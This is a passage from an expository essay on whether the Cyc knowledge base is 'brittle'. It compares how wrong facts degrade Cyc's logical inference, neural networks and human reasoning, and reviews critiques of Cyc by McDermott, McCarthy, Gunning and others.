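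The explanations matter because an error in a patient's record could put the wrong person on the list, and a doctor who reads the reasons might notice. If the system wrongly leaves a patient out, the mistake is harder to catch because there is no explanation to read. The article gives no figures for either kind of mistake, and its information about the system's performance comes from the people selling it.

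The former employee also gave a reason to be careful about crediting such successes to common sense. They wrote that much of what Cyc produced for customers came from algorithms that programmers had written by hand for the project, sometimes the night before a demonstration. Lenat believed that Cyc was deriving these results from general principles, and the programmers didn't always correct him. The former employee suspected that a simpler, specialized program could sometimes have done 90 percent as well with half the effort. This is one person's view, and they also thought that some customers needed Cyc's background knowledge. But if they are right, a successful application may be weak evidence of how well Cyc's general assertions work together.

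### Wrong answers from Cyc

In 2016, Davis wrote that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", even though few of them had used it. He thought the field might be neglecting a valuable resource and proposed an evaluation to find out.

Davis gave several reasons why evaluating Cyc would be difficult. Cyc has no single task, so it has no obvious score, unlike a translation program. Newcomers find it hard to use and harder to inspect, so evaluators would need help from Cycorp. The easiest test for most knowledge bases is to check a random sample of their assertions. Davis presumed that almost all of Cyc's assertions were true, so this test would reveal little. Evaluators would have to measure how much of common sense Cyc covers, and nobody has a list of all common sense to compare it with.

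Davis had presumed that the assertions were true without counting how many were, and in 2020 he found some evidence against this. Cycorp had used Cyc to generate CycIC, a set of questions for testing the common sense of other AI systems, which let outsiders see some of Cyc's own conclusions. In *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, Davis (2020) sorted the questions by pattern and commented on each.

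Thirteen questions were about cars that had just passed an inspection. In one, a Suzuki has passed, and the reader must say which part has no problems: the radar detector, the muffler, the GPS receiver, the tinted window or the DVD player. Davis objected that these questions "aren't even right", because a broken muffler and a broken window would each make a car fail, which gives this question two correct answers.

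The cause could still be missing knowledge. Suppose Cyc had an assertion that inspectors check mufflers but none that they check windows, and the program that wrote the questions counted whatever Cyc couldn't prove as false. The program would then have used "tinted window" as a wrong option even though nobody had entered a false assertion. Somebody may instead have entered a faulty rule about inspections. It's unclear from Davis's notes which happened.

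The thirteen questions make up about half a percent of the roughly 2,700 in the patterns Davis described. That isn't an error rate for Cyc, because most of the other questions are easy. In one pattern, somebody misses a phone call at ten and returns it eleven hours later, and the reader has to work out the time. Another involves bets that no sea is a picnic ham. Davis concluded that the questions mainly showed a huge classification of things and "a random collection of inference techniques".

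### How often was a wrong fact to blame?

Nearly all the failures that people have traced in Cyc itself come from missing knowledge. This includes every gap in Finney's summary of Pratt's visit and at least 17 of the 18 cases in which ResearchCyc didn't help Cox. The failures most likely to have come from wrong knowledge are those on the inspection questions and any points Cycorp lost on the chemistry exam because of incorrect entries. The false statement about Lewis acids is better documented, but it was in SRI's system. There is no recorded case in these tests of a single wrong fact making Cyc useless for everything else.

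This supports the charge of brittleness as McCarthy and Lenat first meant it, that a system fails outside the range of what somebody has entered. It gives much less support to the former intern's version. But the tests were more likely to find gaps than errors. Pratt and Cox looked for common knowledge that Cyc ought to have. Asking about a missing fact reveals the gap immediately, but a wrong fact shows up only if a question depends on it and the person asking already knows the right answer.

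The evaluation that Davis proposed in 2016 would have sorted failures more systematically. For each inference, he wanted to find out whether Cyc contained the necessary knowledge. If it did, evaluators would ask whether the engine could draw the conclusion and, if not, whether the method was too weak, the computation was too slow, or Cyc preferred an invalid answer. If the knowledge was missing, they would ask how much work it would take to add it without making other answers worse. He estimated that the evaluation would take four or five outside experts several months each, spread over a couple of years, plus help from someone at Cycorp.

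Even that wouldn't measure how quickly Cyc's answers get worse as errors accumulate. Groot, ten Teije and van Harmelen, in *A quantitative analysis of the robustness of knowledge-based systems through degradation studies*, propose a method that would. They gradually make a system's data or knowledge incomplete or incorrect and record how its output changes. They tried this on a large program that classifies vegetation. To test Cyc this way, one would take questions that it answers correctly, corrupt one assertion in a thousand, then one in a hundred, and count how many it still answers correctly each time.

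## Does human reasoning hold up better when a fact is slightly wrong?

The former intern claimed that a slightly wrong fact makes Cyc's reasoning fail but makes a person's reasoning only slightly worse. The claim about people is easier to test. For more than forty years, psychologists have given people questions with a small error in them, or reports that later turned out to be false, and recorded how they responded.

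A false premise can mislead people too. Someone who believes Trump was born in June 1944 and remembers that Roosevelt died in 1945 will conclude, as the inference engine did, that Roosevelt was president when Trump was born. If people do better than Cyc, they must be doing something in addition to drawing conclusions from their premises.

### Where graceful degradation comes from

The phrase comes from engineering. In 1986, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues made it part of the argument about minds and symbolic programs in two volumes on parallel distributed processing, their name for computing with neural networks. In these networks, many simple units send signals to one another through connections of varying strength.

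They pointed out that a person's performance usually declines gradually as more neurons die, and that no single neuron's loss brings everything down. In a conventional program, one faulty step can do that. They asked readers to imagine a computer with one broken instruction. Nothing goes wrong until a process uses that instruction, and then that process fails. A wrong assertion in a knowledge base behaves in much the same way.

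The brain's advantage comes from the number of its connections. By the estimates of the time, a neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receives signals through 1,000 to 100,000 connections, and one or a few signals are rarely enough to make it fire. A unit that receives a signal from each of 100 others and switches on if at least 60 arrive will still work after losing any 40 of them, while a proof with 100 premises can't lose even one. Each connection also helps to produce many answers, so cutting it weakens all of them slightly instead of removing one answer entirely.

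Rumelhart and his colleagues also considered what happens when some of the information is wrong, which is closer to the intern's complaint. One of their networks stores 27 imaginary members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each person has a unit connected to units for his gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. To find someone, you switch on the units for what you know about him and see which person's unit becomes most active.

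Ken, for example, is a Shark in his twenties, a single burglar with a high-school education. If you wrongly describe him as a college graduate, he still fits four of the five properties, and nobody else fits more than three. A program that looks for an exact match would find nobody. But if you wrongly call him a drug pusher instead, Nick and Fred also fit four properties. Counting matches is a simplification, because activity in the network also spreads between similar people, but the 1986 volumes likewise stated that an error in the description does no serious harm unless it makes the description point to somebody else. Errors in Trump's birth date were harmless up to a similar limit.

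### Damaging a network on purpose

In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a network to produce a word's meaning from its spelling, and then damaged it. The network learned 40 short words, such as "cat", "mug" and "bone". It represented meanings with 68 features, such as "has legs" and "made of metal", and a typical word had about 15 of them. Given a word, the network produced a rough first set of features, then adjusted them toward the nearest meaning it had learned.

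The researchers removed units, cut connections or added random noise. The damaged network often made near misses. It might read "cat" as "dog", which has a similar meaning, as "cot", which has a similar spelling, or as "rat", which is similar in both. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, make the same mix of errors. One patient read "thunder" as "storm".

Some knowledge survived even when the network couldn't produce a word. In one test, Hinton and Shallice cut all the connections from the features to a group of units that help correct the network's first guess. The network still got 40 percent of the words right. When it failed to produce a word, its output was closest to the right category, such as animals or foods, 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. By contrast, an inference engine that lacks Truman's height doesn't return a height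 close to it.

The decline, though gradual, could still be steep. When the researchers cut 30 percent of the connections leading from the letters, the network got only 35 percent of the words right, and when it failed to produce a word, it had the right category only 48 percent of the time. This was a tiny network with much less redundancy than a brain.

A single answer can also be completely wrong. In an even smaller network that Hinton built with Terrence Sejnowski, removing one of the 20 units in the middle layer made only 1.4 percent of the answers wrong, but 59 percent of those were the exact meaning of another word. A user who got one of those answers would have been as badly misled as someone who got Roosevelt's height instead of Truman's.

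A knowledge base's performance also degrades gradually when averaged over many questions. If somebody deletes one assertion in a hundred at random, it will still answer about 95 percent of the questions that have a single proof with five premises. But on any one question, a proof that loses a premise fails completely, while a damaged network may still produce something close to the right answer.

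Human performance doesn't always decline gradually with brain damage either. Damage to one side of the brain often has little or no effect, while a comparable amount of damage to both sides can be catastrophic. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found the same difference in a neural network. The detailed results of such simulations can also depend on how the network is trained. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, rebuilt a later model meant to explain why some patients have more trouble naming animals than artifacts such as tools. When they used a different set of training examples, cutting connections had the opposite effect. Their criticism concerns which abilities suffer most, not whether performance declines gradually.

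These experiments concern damaged parts, whereas a misinformed person has a healthy brain. Redundancy among neurons doesn't correct a wrong fact, such as a mistaken date.

### Moses and the ark

If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most will answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first studied this in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be impossible to answer, then asked them four questions of this kind. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), people who had the relevant knowledge missed the error 52 percent of the time.

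When Erickson and Mattson asked people to judge statements true or false, and put the wrong name first, the rate at which people missed the error fell to 27 percent. When they replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. The error has to be small, as it is with Moses, who, like Noah, is a male leader from the Bible.

Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) collects two decades of such experiments. They show that people miss the error less often when the sentence draws attention to the wrong name. In a French study, 9 percent of answers missed the error when the sentence emphasized that name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark", compared with 34 percent when it emphasized another word.

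A common explanation is partial matching, in which people compare the question with what they remember and, if enough of it fits, answer from memory without checking every word. Hearing works in a similar way. In a 1970 experiment, Richard Warren played people the word "legislature" with one sound replaced by a noise. They heard the missing sound as if it were there and had great difficulty saying where in the word the noise had occurred.

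The former intern could fairly count the Moses illusion as a success for people. Someone who asks about Moses and the ark almost certainly wants to know about the animals and expects the answer "two." But the participants in these experiments had been told to watch for faulty questions, and they still missed the error about half the time. They missed it because of the same tolerance that let them recover the intended question.

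People can't easily stop tolerating small errors. In 1991 Reder and Kusbit told some people to ignore small errors and answer the intended question, and told others to take every question literally. The literal task was harder. It would have been easier if people noticed the errors and then chose to overlook them, because it leaves out the overlooking. Büttner's table gives 76 percent correct answers for people allowed to ignore errors, against 62 or 42 percent for those who weren't, depending on how many terms in the question were related to the answer.

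Speckmann and Unkelbach then gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained an error, and made errors easy to flag by including "can't say" as an option in every question. The students still answered 49 percent of the faulty questions as if they were sound. They also chose "can't say" for 11 percent of the sound questions, so being more suspicious would have led them to reject more of those. Some of the students may not have known the facts, since a separate group from the same population could answer only 70 percent of the questions in open form. But in a second experiment, excluding questions about facts that people didn't know reduced the rate only from 54 to 52 percent. Paying people for correct answers helped only a little.

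People do somewhat better with more time. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 Americans five seconds to answer each question while remembering a pattern of crosses. Then they could think for as long as they liked and answer again. One faulty question was who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. People got 20 percent of the faulty questions right under pressure and 36 percent after thinking, compared with 89 and 92 percent of the sound ones.

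The same researchers found that people who missed an error were less confident in their answers than people answering sound questions, even under time pressure. They had apparently sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say what. This favors human reasoning, because an inference engine's answer includes no such sign of doubt.

If a logic system's knowledge base records only that Noah took two animals of each kind, the question about Moses matches no assertion, and the engine finds no answer. That is close to "can't say", so the system would do better than most people on the experimenters' terms. But it would return the same empty result for Nixon, or for a misspelled Noah, and the user couldn't tell from that result that changing one name would fix the question. An engine that only matches symbols can't give the most helpful reply, "Two, but that was Noah", and people who miss the error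 don't give it either.

### Believing a report after its correction

In the Moses experiments, the error is in the question, while the person's memory is correct. The intern complained about errors in the stored knowledge. A closer test is to give people a false fact, let them reason with it, and then tell them it was false.

In 1994, Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet held cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Readers did it less often when the reports offered another cause, such as arson.

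A system with truth maintenance wouldn't make this mistake, because it would withdraw those explanations along with the assertion about the closet. It might then have no explanation for the smoke, a gap people seem reluctant to leave. Some researchers think the effect is a failure to update or retrieve a memory. Others, according to the recent paper *To be continued*, think people can remember the correction and still reason as if they had never received it.

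Estimates of the effect's size differ widely. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections don't entirely remove the influence of false information. The remaining influence was small, a correlation of −0.05, equivalent in size to about 0.1 standard deviations. Another meta-analysis, *Debunking*, covered a similar number of people and found persistence of between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, roughly ten times as large.

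*Debunking* also found that false information persisted more strongly when people had come up with reasons to support it. This fits the comparison with Cyc, because reasons worked out from a false report are further conclusions. If people keep no record of where those reasons came from, the reasons can survive the correction and make the report look plausible again.

Researchers disagree most sharply about false claims in science. Chan and Albarracin's original analysis of 75 studies found that attempts to correct such claims don't succeed on average. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes this finding, which Chan and Albarracin (2025) restated in reply. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, advises against taking such averages at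 face value, because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. It's safest to conclude that corrections often leave some of the false claim's influence in place, and that how much depends on the case.

Experts can also be misled by a false premise. At the trial of Sally Clark in England in 1999, the pediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two infants dying naturally of cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for one such death. Squaring is correct if the two deaths are independent, but they may not be, since children in one family share genes and a home. If a first death raised the chance of a second to 1 in 100, for instance, the chance of both would be about 1 in 854,000, roughly 85 times as high as Meadow's figure. The jury convicted Clark of murdering her two sons.

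The Royal Statistical Society, which had not started from the same assumption, later objected publicly to the figure. An appeal court freed Clark in 2003, chiefly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results. The case shows that people can start from one faulty assumption, reason correctly from it, and reach a conclusion that is far off, which is the failure the intern attributed to Cyc. One case can't show how often experts do this.

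### Near matches, second sources and absurd results

"Graceful degradation" covers several different abilities, and Cyc's position differs for each of them.

People accept approximate matches. They treat Moses as Noah in a question about the ark, and they would readily treat `dateOfBirth` as `birthDate`. Logical deduction can't do this, even in principle. A rule applies only if its conditions hold exactly, and nothing about Moses follows from a fact about Noah. A programmer can add a separate component that suggests similar terms, and in 1985 Lenat's group already planned to use analogies when exact knowledge ran out. But such a component guesses, so it can reach a false conclusion from true premises. The Moses experiments suggest that approximate matching leads people into errors too.

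People can also check one memory against another. Someone who thinks that Trump was born in 1944 may also remember that Trump, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush were born within ten weeks of one another in 1946, and so begin to doubt the earlier date. A logic-based program can do this too, and Cyc's argumentation was designed for it. In practice, Cyc often lacked a second way to reach the answer, because it was missing facts as basic as the connection between hunger and starvation. People usually have more knowledge to draw on, but many readers of the warehouse reports still used the false statement even though they remembered its correction.

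Finally, people sometimes notice that a result is absurd, though less often than one might expect. In 1993 Barton and Sanford described an accident and asked people where to bury the survivors. According to Büttner's summary, 60 percent noticed anything odd. When the question was about burying the injured, who are also alive, 17.5 percent did. In another experiment, between 26 and 46 percent noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, and between 73 and 93 percent when it was a bicycle crash. A plane crash makes people think of deaths, so a burial seems to fit.

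A logic system could do better here. If its knowledge base contained the rules that people bury only the dead and that anyone injured is alive, it could find the conflict as easily for a plane crash as for a bicycle crash. The theorem prover that derived 0 = 2 from two death tolls did something similar. But somebody has to enter the rules, and the program has to check for conflicts before it answers. The chemistry programs that gave an alkaline result for a weak acid would have needed both a relevant rule and such a check.

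## Is the fault in the logic, the symbols or the amount of knowledge?

Deduction can't treat Moses as Noah or `dateOfBirth` as `birthDate`, but people do both without trying. Some critics concluded from such differences that logic was the wrong tool for common sense. Others blamed Cyc's symbols, which may have meaning only for the person typing them. Lenat thought the system didn't have enough knowledge yet. Later researchers thought a machine should learn its knowledge rather than have people type it in.

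Each explanation implies a different repair, and they differ on how much harm a wrong fact should do. It is hard to tell from Cyc's history which is right. Guha and Lenat wrote in 1990 that a failure might indicate whether the symbolic approach was flawed, and how. Copeland replied that Cyc might equally fail because the task was too hard, which would reveal little about the project's assumptions.

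### Is thinking mostly deduction?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had himself tried to write common sense down in logic. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he explained why he had lost faith in the plan to write down what people know about the everyday world first and worry about programs later. A list of assertions does nothing by itself. You can judge it only by what follows from it, which in logic means what you can deduce from it. The plan therefore works only if deduction makes up a large share of ordinary thinking, and McDermott had come to believe that it doesn't.

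One of his examples is explaining how an empty soda cup came to be somewhere. A sensible guess is that somebody drank the soda and left the cup behind, but the cup doesn't imply this, since the wind may have blown it there from somewhere else. Deduction easily gets from the cause to the cup, because if somebody drinks the soda and leaves the cup, there will be an empty cup. Explaining the cup requires reasoning from effect to cause, and several causes fit.

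John McCarthy, whose lecture on MYCIN had given the word "brittle" its original meaning, replied point by point in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that explaining the cup takes something besides deduction, but said that deduction was still an essential part of it. His own example was measuring a building with a barometer and a watch. You drop the barometer from the roof, time its fall, and use the formula

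*s* = ½*gt*²

where *s* is the height, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. If the barometer takes three seconds to land, the building is about 44 meters tall. That last step is pure deduction. But common sense has to choose the formula and decide what to time, and it has to do so without precise measurements or a clear boundary between the barometer and the rest of the world.

McCarthy admitted that nobody yet had a formal language general enough for common-sense knowledge. He still called logic "the only game in town", and he was willing to bet that anyone who invented a different notation would end up putting most of logic back in. He also reported that his group had produced two new systems that correctly solved the loaded gun puzzle, which McDermott and his student Steve Hanks had devised to show that logics with defaults could miss an obvious conclusion. He conceded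 that McDermott might find a harder puzzle that would take years to solve.

The following year, McCarthy gave Lenat and Feigenbaum a problem that shows why logic is hard to avoid. A system has plenty of knowledge about horses and about children's birthday parties, but nothing that connects the two. If somebody suggests bringing a horse to a party, the system must work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, what the others should do while one of them rides, and what to do if some are afraid. The answers depend on combining facts about both subjects, and logic can combine any assertions that share a term, even if nobody foresaw the combination.

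Other critics thought McDermott had been too gentle. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and doesn't want to believe it. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, argued that contradiction was the root of the trouble. He asked whether the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would be safe on July 1, 1987. One model of the plant implies that it would be and another that it wouldn't, and deduction offers no way to choose between them. People settle such questions by debate and negotiation. Hewitt called each of these small, internally consistent models a "microtheory", the word Cyc also uses for its contexts.

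Jon Doyle, then at Carnegie Mellon University, largely agreed with McDermott but thought the mistake was to treat reasoning as a structure of statements when it is something people do. Infinitely many conclusions follow from anyone's beliefs, and most aren't worth drawing. Doyle (1987) pointed out in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* that beliefs alone can't determine which ones are, because that depends on what the reasoner wants. He therefore described a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, and thought a reasoner could likewise choose rationally which belief to blame for a contradiction.

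If these critics were right, Cyc needed ways to weigh rival arguments and choose among assumptions. Microtheories and argumentation gave it many of these, but Cyc still didn't acquire common sense. That counts somewhat against the idea that too much deduction was its main problem. McDermott's defenders could reply that these changes didn't go far enough, because each argument Cyc weighs is still a deduction that needs all its premises.

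### Concepts that never quite match

When DARPA, the American defense research agency, was planning new research on common sense, Gunning (2018) wrote in its *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* that Cyc was impressive but had not become a generally useful source of common sense. He gave "the brittleness of symbolic logic" as the main reason.

He meant that Cyc defines its concepts with sharp boundaries, so they never quite match the human concepts they stand for. Questions in ordinary English never quite match Cyc's concepts either, and its general categories need tailoring for each application. Together, these problems make a system as large as Cyc hard for developers to understand and use.

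This complaint differs from the former intern's, although both use the word "brittle" in connection with logic. Gunning's mismatches can occur even when every assertion in the knowledge base is true. The closest example so far is the birth date stored under the wrong predicate, where the fact is right but the chain of inference still stops.

Gunning proposed replacing exact symbols with embeddings. An embedding represents a word or concept as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that appear around it in a large amount of text. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program could then detect that "birth date" and "date of birth" are similar without anyone entering that they mean the same thing. Similarity is a matter of degree, so a slightly wrong word can still lead to the right concept.

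The same tolerance can cause mistakes, as the Moses experiments showed with people. "Moses" and "Noah" also appear in similar contexts, so a program that accepts close matches may miss the difference. Gunning acknowledged that embeddings had limitations and that researchers were still looking for good ways to reason with them.

He offered no count of failed queries to support his ranking of causes. Cox's test of ResearchCyc offers a little evidence, but it also shows how hard it is to tell a concept that is too rigid from one that is missing. Some of Cox's 20 sentence pairs failed because Cyc's sense of a word didn't fit. For example, Cyc had a concept for a pitcher that holds water but none for a baseball pitcher. An ontologist could have repaired that case by adding the missing concept, without changing the logic.

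### What do the symbols mean to the machine?

In 1985 Lenat's group complained that a label in a medical program might as well be "F083". McDermott had made a similar complaint about AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed that the program understood something. He recommended using a meaningless name like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

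Here is what happens to the fact about Bill Clinton, and the rule that presidents are people, when meaningless names replace the English ones:

`(G1 G2 G3)`

`(#$implies (G1 ?X G3) (G1 ?X G4))`

The English names make no difference to the inference engine, which still concludes `(G1 G2 G4)`. But without them, a reader can no longer tell that this means Clinton is a person. It could equally mean that Fido is a dog, if G3 stands for poodles and G4 for dogs.

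Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave this complaint as one of his reasons for dismissing Cyc in a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He called such symbols suggestively named tokens of Lisp, the programming language used for much of early AI. He also argued that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in that order, but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that nobody can train a chimp to do, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good place to start.

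Lenat's group tried to give empty labels meaning by connecting them to other labels. A participant in the 2008 debate explained why this might work. With its names removed, "The cat is on the mat" could just as well be about a dog under a sofa. But if the knowledge base also describes the shape of a cat's pupils, a dog no longer fits. The symbol for "pupil" then needs its own assertions about eyes and light, and the symbols in those assertions need more in turn. With enough assertions, only one interpretation might fit them all, much as a long coded message usually has only one sensible solution.

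This is a good answer to the charge that the symbols could mean anything, but it doesn't give the program a way to recognize a cat. A codebreaker can tell when a solution makes sense because she already speaks the language. Similarly, a person finds the right interpretation of Cyc's symbols by comparing them with the world he has seen, but the program can compare them only with other symbols.

In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued against Lenat and Feigenbaum that what a representation means depends partly on how a system uses it and how the system itself takes part in the world. An encyclopedia is useful because its readers already live in the world it describes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long held that much of common sense is skill, such as knowing how far to stand from someone during a conversation,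 and that no list of facts amounts to a skill.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had partly granted this. They noticed that everyday language is full of metaphors that are ultimately based on bodily experiences such as pain, cold, up and down. But they thought it was enough to describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail for the system to understand people who perceive, feel and move. That seems right for many questions, since a program can report Truman's height without having seen him.

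It seems less adequate for Gunning's question of whether an elephant can fit through the doorway. People probably picture the elephant and the door, while Cyc would need assertions about the sizes of both and a rule about when one thing fits through another. If this explanation is correct, Cyc should have the most trouble with things that people see or imagine and therefore never think of writing down. Pratt's visit fits that expectation, since Cyc had an assertion that the Earth has an atmosphere but none that the sky is blue. But an ontologist could have fixed that by typing one more assertion, so the example doesn't show that Cyc needed vision.

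Gunning's remedy was to have machines learn about objects, places and people's intentions from experience, as children do. He wanted to test them against what developmental psychologists had found in children up to 18 months old. One such test measures surprise. A baby tends to look longer when an object seems to vanish or pass through another, and a machine with the right expectations should also detect that something is wrong. Cyc's builders had instead started with the knowledge an adult needs to read an encyclopedia.

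### Too little knowledge

Lenat's confidence in large amounts of knowledge came from experience with smaller programs. Lenat and Feigenbaum described Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one molecule with 20 carbon atoms, geometry alone allowed almost 43 million structures. Each kind of chemical knowledge that the builders added ruled some of them out:

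| Knowledge in use | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

With the last set of rules, there was nothing left to search. The builders hadn't made the program cleverer in any general sense.

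The other lesson came from two programs Lenat had written to make discoveries. The Automated Mathematician began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them. Its successor, Eurisko, could also look for new rules of thumb. Both started well but then stopped finding much that was new. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the programs' small initial store of knowledge, and compared them to a campfire that dies because it is too far from the trees. They concluded that a program with little knowledge will also learn slowly.

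They explained graceful degradation in the same way. An expert system performs well within the limits of its knowledge but fails abruptly beyond them. People's performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can look for breaks as she would look for leaks in a water pipe, switch the circuit off and on, or hit it. If somebody drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, most people would realize that it still works for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through. No expert system of the time could work that out unless its builders had anticipated the hole.

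Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated the knowledge required at somewhat under a million frames, the records with slots that Cyc then used. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which makes 900,000. Another, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, which makes 800,000 over about 200,000 hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the work to take 200 person-years of labor over a decade and cost $50 million, after which the system would learn faster by reading than people could type.

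By Liu's figures, Cyc has since used ten times the labor and four times the money. Its 30 million assertions can't be compared directly with a million frames, but if each frame has 30 filled slots, the amounts are the same. Liu says Cyc supposedly had enough knowledge to start learning by itself in 2016, but nine years later found no sign that it would reach general intelligence. The natural reading is that Lenat and Feigenbaum's prediction failed.

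This is compatible with their theory, which doesn't specify which addition of knowledge will be decisive. In Dendral's table, for example, basic chemistry removed only 16 percent of the remaining structures, and somebody who stopped there might have decided that more knowledge was of little use. The next set of rules removed all but one of a million. A defender of Cyc can always say that the decisive knowledge is still to come, but if no failure can count against the theory, funders have little reason to keep paying.

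The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several reviews of the book on Cyc in 1993. McDermott, one of the skeptics, doubted that a lack of explicitly represented knowledge was what held AI back. Guha and Lenat replied in *Re: CycLing Paper Reviews* (1993) that Cyc was an engineering effort to build something many programs could use, not solely a test of a hypothesis. If Cyc rested on one central assumption, they wrote, it was that content was the bottleneck, and adjusting an empty architecture could achieve only so much. They had changed Cyc's language and code when particular content required it.

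Even if content matters, the choice of content for Cyc is open to question. Cyc included an assertion that the human resources department plays the main part in a company's hiring. A five-year-old has never heard of such a department, but nobody would call her unintelligent for that, because she can learn about companies later. If the aim was a system that could start learning by itself, a five-year-old's knowledge would have been a better target than an employee's. Pratt's questions about food and the sky suggest that Cyc still lacked some of what a five-year-old knows.

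In 2008, Hanson agreed with Lenat's diagnosis. He thought Eurisko showed that AI learns slowly because it has so little knowledge, and he admired the size and scope of Cyc's knowledge base. He expected anybody building a serious AI to want to import it, but another participant pointed out that no large independent project had done so. Hanson also expected programs to be able to use Cyc's tidy assertions well before they could use ordinary human writing, which one commenter questioned. The commenter's doubt proved justified, since the language models of the following decade learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc first.

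### Learned or typed in

That outcome also supports the view that the mistake was entering knowledge by hand. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos counted Cyc as a failure because it always needed more facts and couldn't learn them on its own. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the point more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but the gains stopped, and general methods that could use ever more computing power overtook the hand-built ones.

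One participant in the debate about Cyc observed that people had written hundreds of books that could help a motivated reader become a strong amateur at Go, but nobody had written a program that played that well. He concluded that having the information was easy and using it was hard. Eight years later DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned from recorded games and playing against itself, beat one of the best players in the world.

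Lenat wanted machines to learn, but he thought people had to enter knowledge by hand first. He and Feigenbaum drew learning as a curve that starts almost flat, because a system with no knowledge learns next to nothing, and rises as its knowledge grows. Entering knowledge by hand goes at a steady pace, so they argued that people should do it until the curves cross, then let the machine read, and finally let it do its own research. They didn't think infants were a counterexample, since evolution has prepared a baby's brain for learning. They also mocked colleagues who hoped for a short cut, listing "If only our neural net were big enough" among several wishes that they said would not come true.

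Much larger networks, far more text and far more computing power than anyone had in 1987 brought that wish much closer to coming true than Lenat and Feigenbaum expected. Their curve for learning underestimated how well a system can learn when it starts with almost no hand-entered facts. They may still have been right that typing was the fastest way to get knowledge into a program in the 1980s. Sutton's argument doesn't show otherwise, because it depends on later growth in computing power.

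Learning also failed to solve the problem when the machine learned a list of separate facts. Tom Mitchell's Never-Ending Language Learner, at Carnegie Mellon, started with a few hundred categories and relations and 10 to 15 examples of each. From January 2010 it read the web around the clock, with some correction from people. Gunning reported in 2018 that it had collected 120 million beliefs, such as that the Maple Leafs had won the Stanley Cup, each with a confidence score. People had typed in almost none of these beliefs, and there were eight times as many of them as there were assertions in Cyc two years earlier.

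Yet Gunning judged that this system had not produced broadly useful common sense either. Its beliefs were ambiguous and inconsistent, and it could do little with them except look up answers. A machine that learns assertions doesn't need people to type them in, but it can end up with more errors and still needs a way to reason. This suggests that the later successes came from learning a different kind of representation as well as from learning itself.

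### How much should one wrong date matter?

Suppose again that somebody has entered 1944 as Trump's birth year, and a user asks how tall the president was when Trump was born. The explanations for Cyc's disappointing record differ on what damage the wrong year would do.

If the fault lies in deduction, the error alone ruins the answer. Ten million true assertions elsewhere, a camera or a better way of acquiring knowledge wouldn't help a chain of reasoning that uses the wrong date. Only this explanation fully supports the former intern's complaint about such chains, though even here one error doesn't usually stop the whole system.

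The view that the symbols mean nothing to the machine only partly supports the charge of brittleness. Meaningless symbols don't make a chain of inference fail, but the machine can't check them against the world and notice that something is wrong. This matters a good deal if the false assertion is that bread is a drink, since a person can look at a slice of bread. It matters much less for a birth date. Nobody can tell from Trump's face that he was born in 1946 rather than 1944, so a person who doubts the date has to check other records, as Cyc would.

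If Cyc's trouble was too little knowledge, a wrong date should do less harm as the knowledge base grows, because more facts can contradict it and more inferences can reach an answer without it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined something like an immune system that would continually cross-check assertions in the background. But growth helps only if the added facts are independent of the wrong one.

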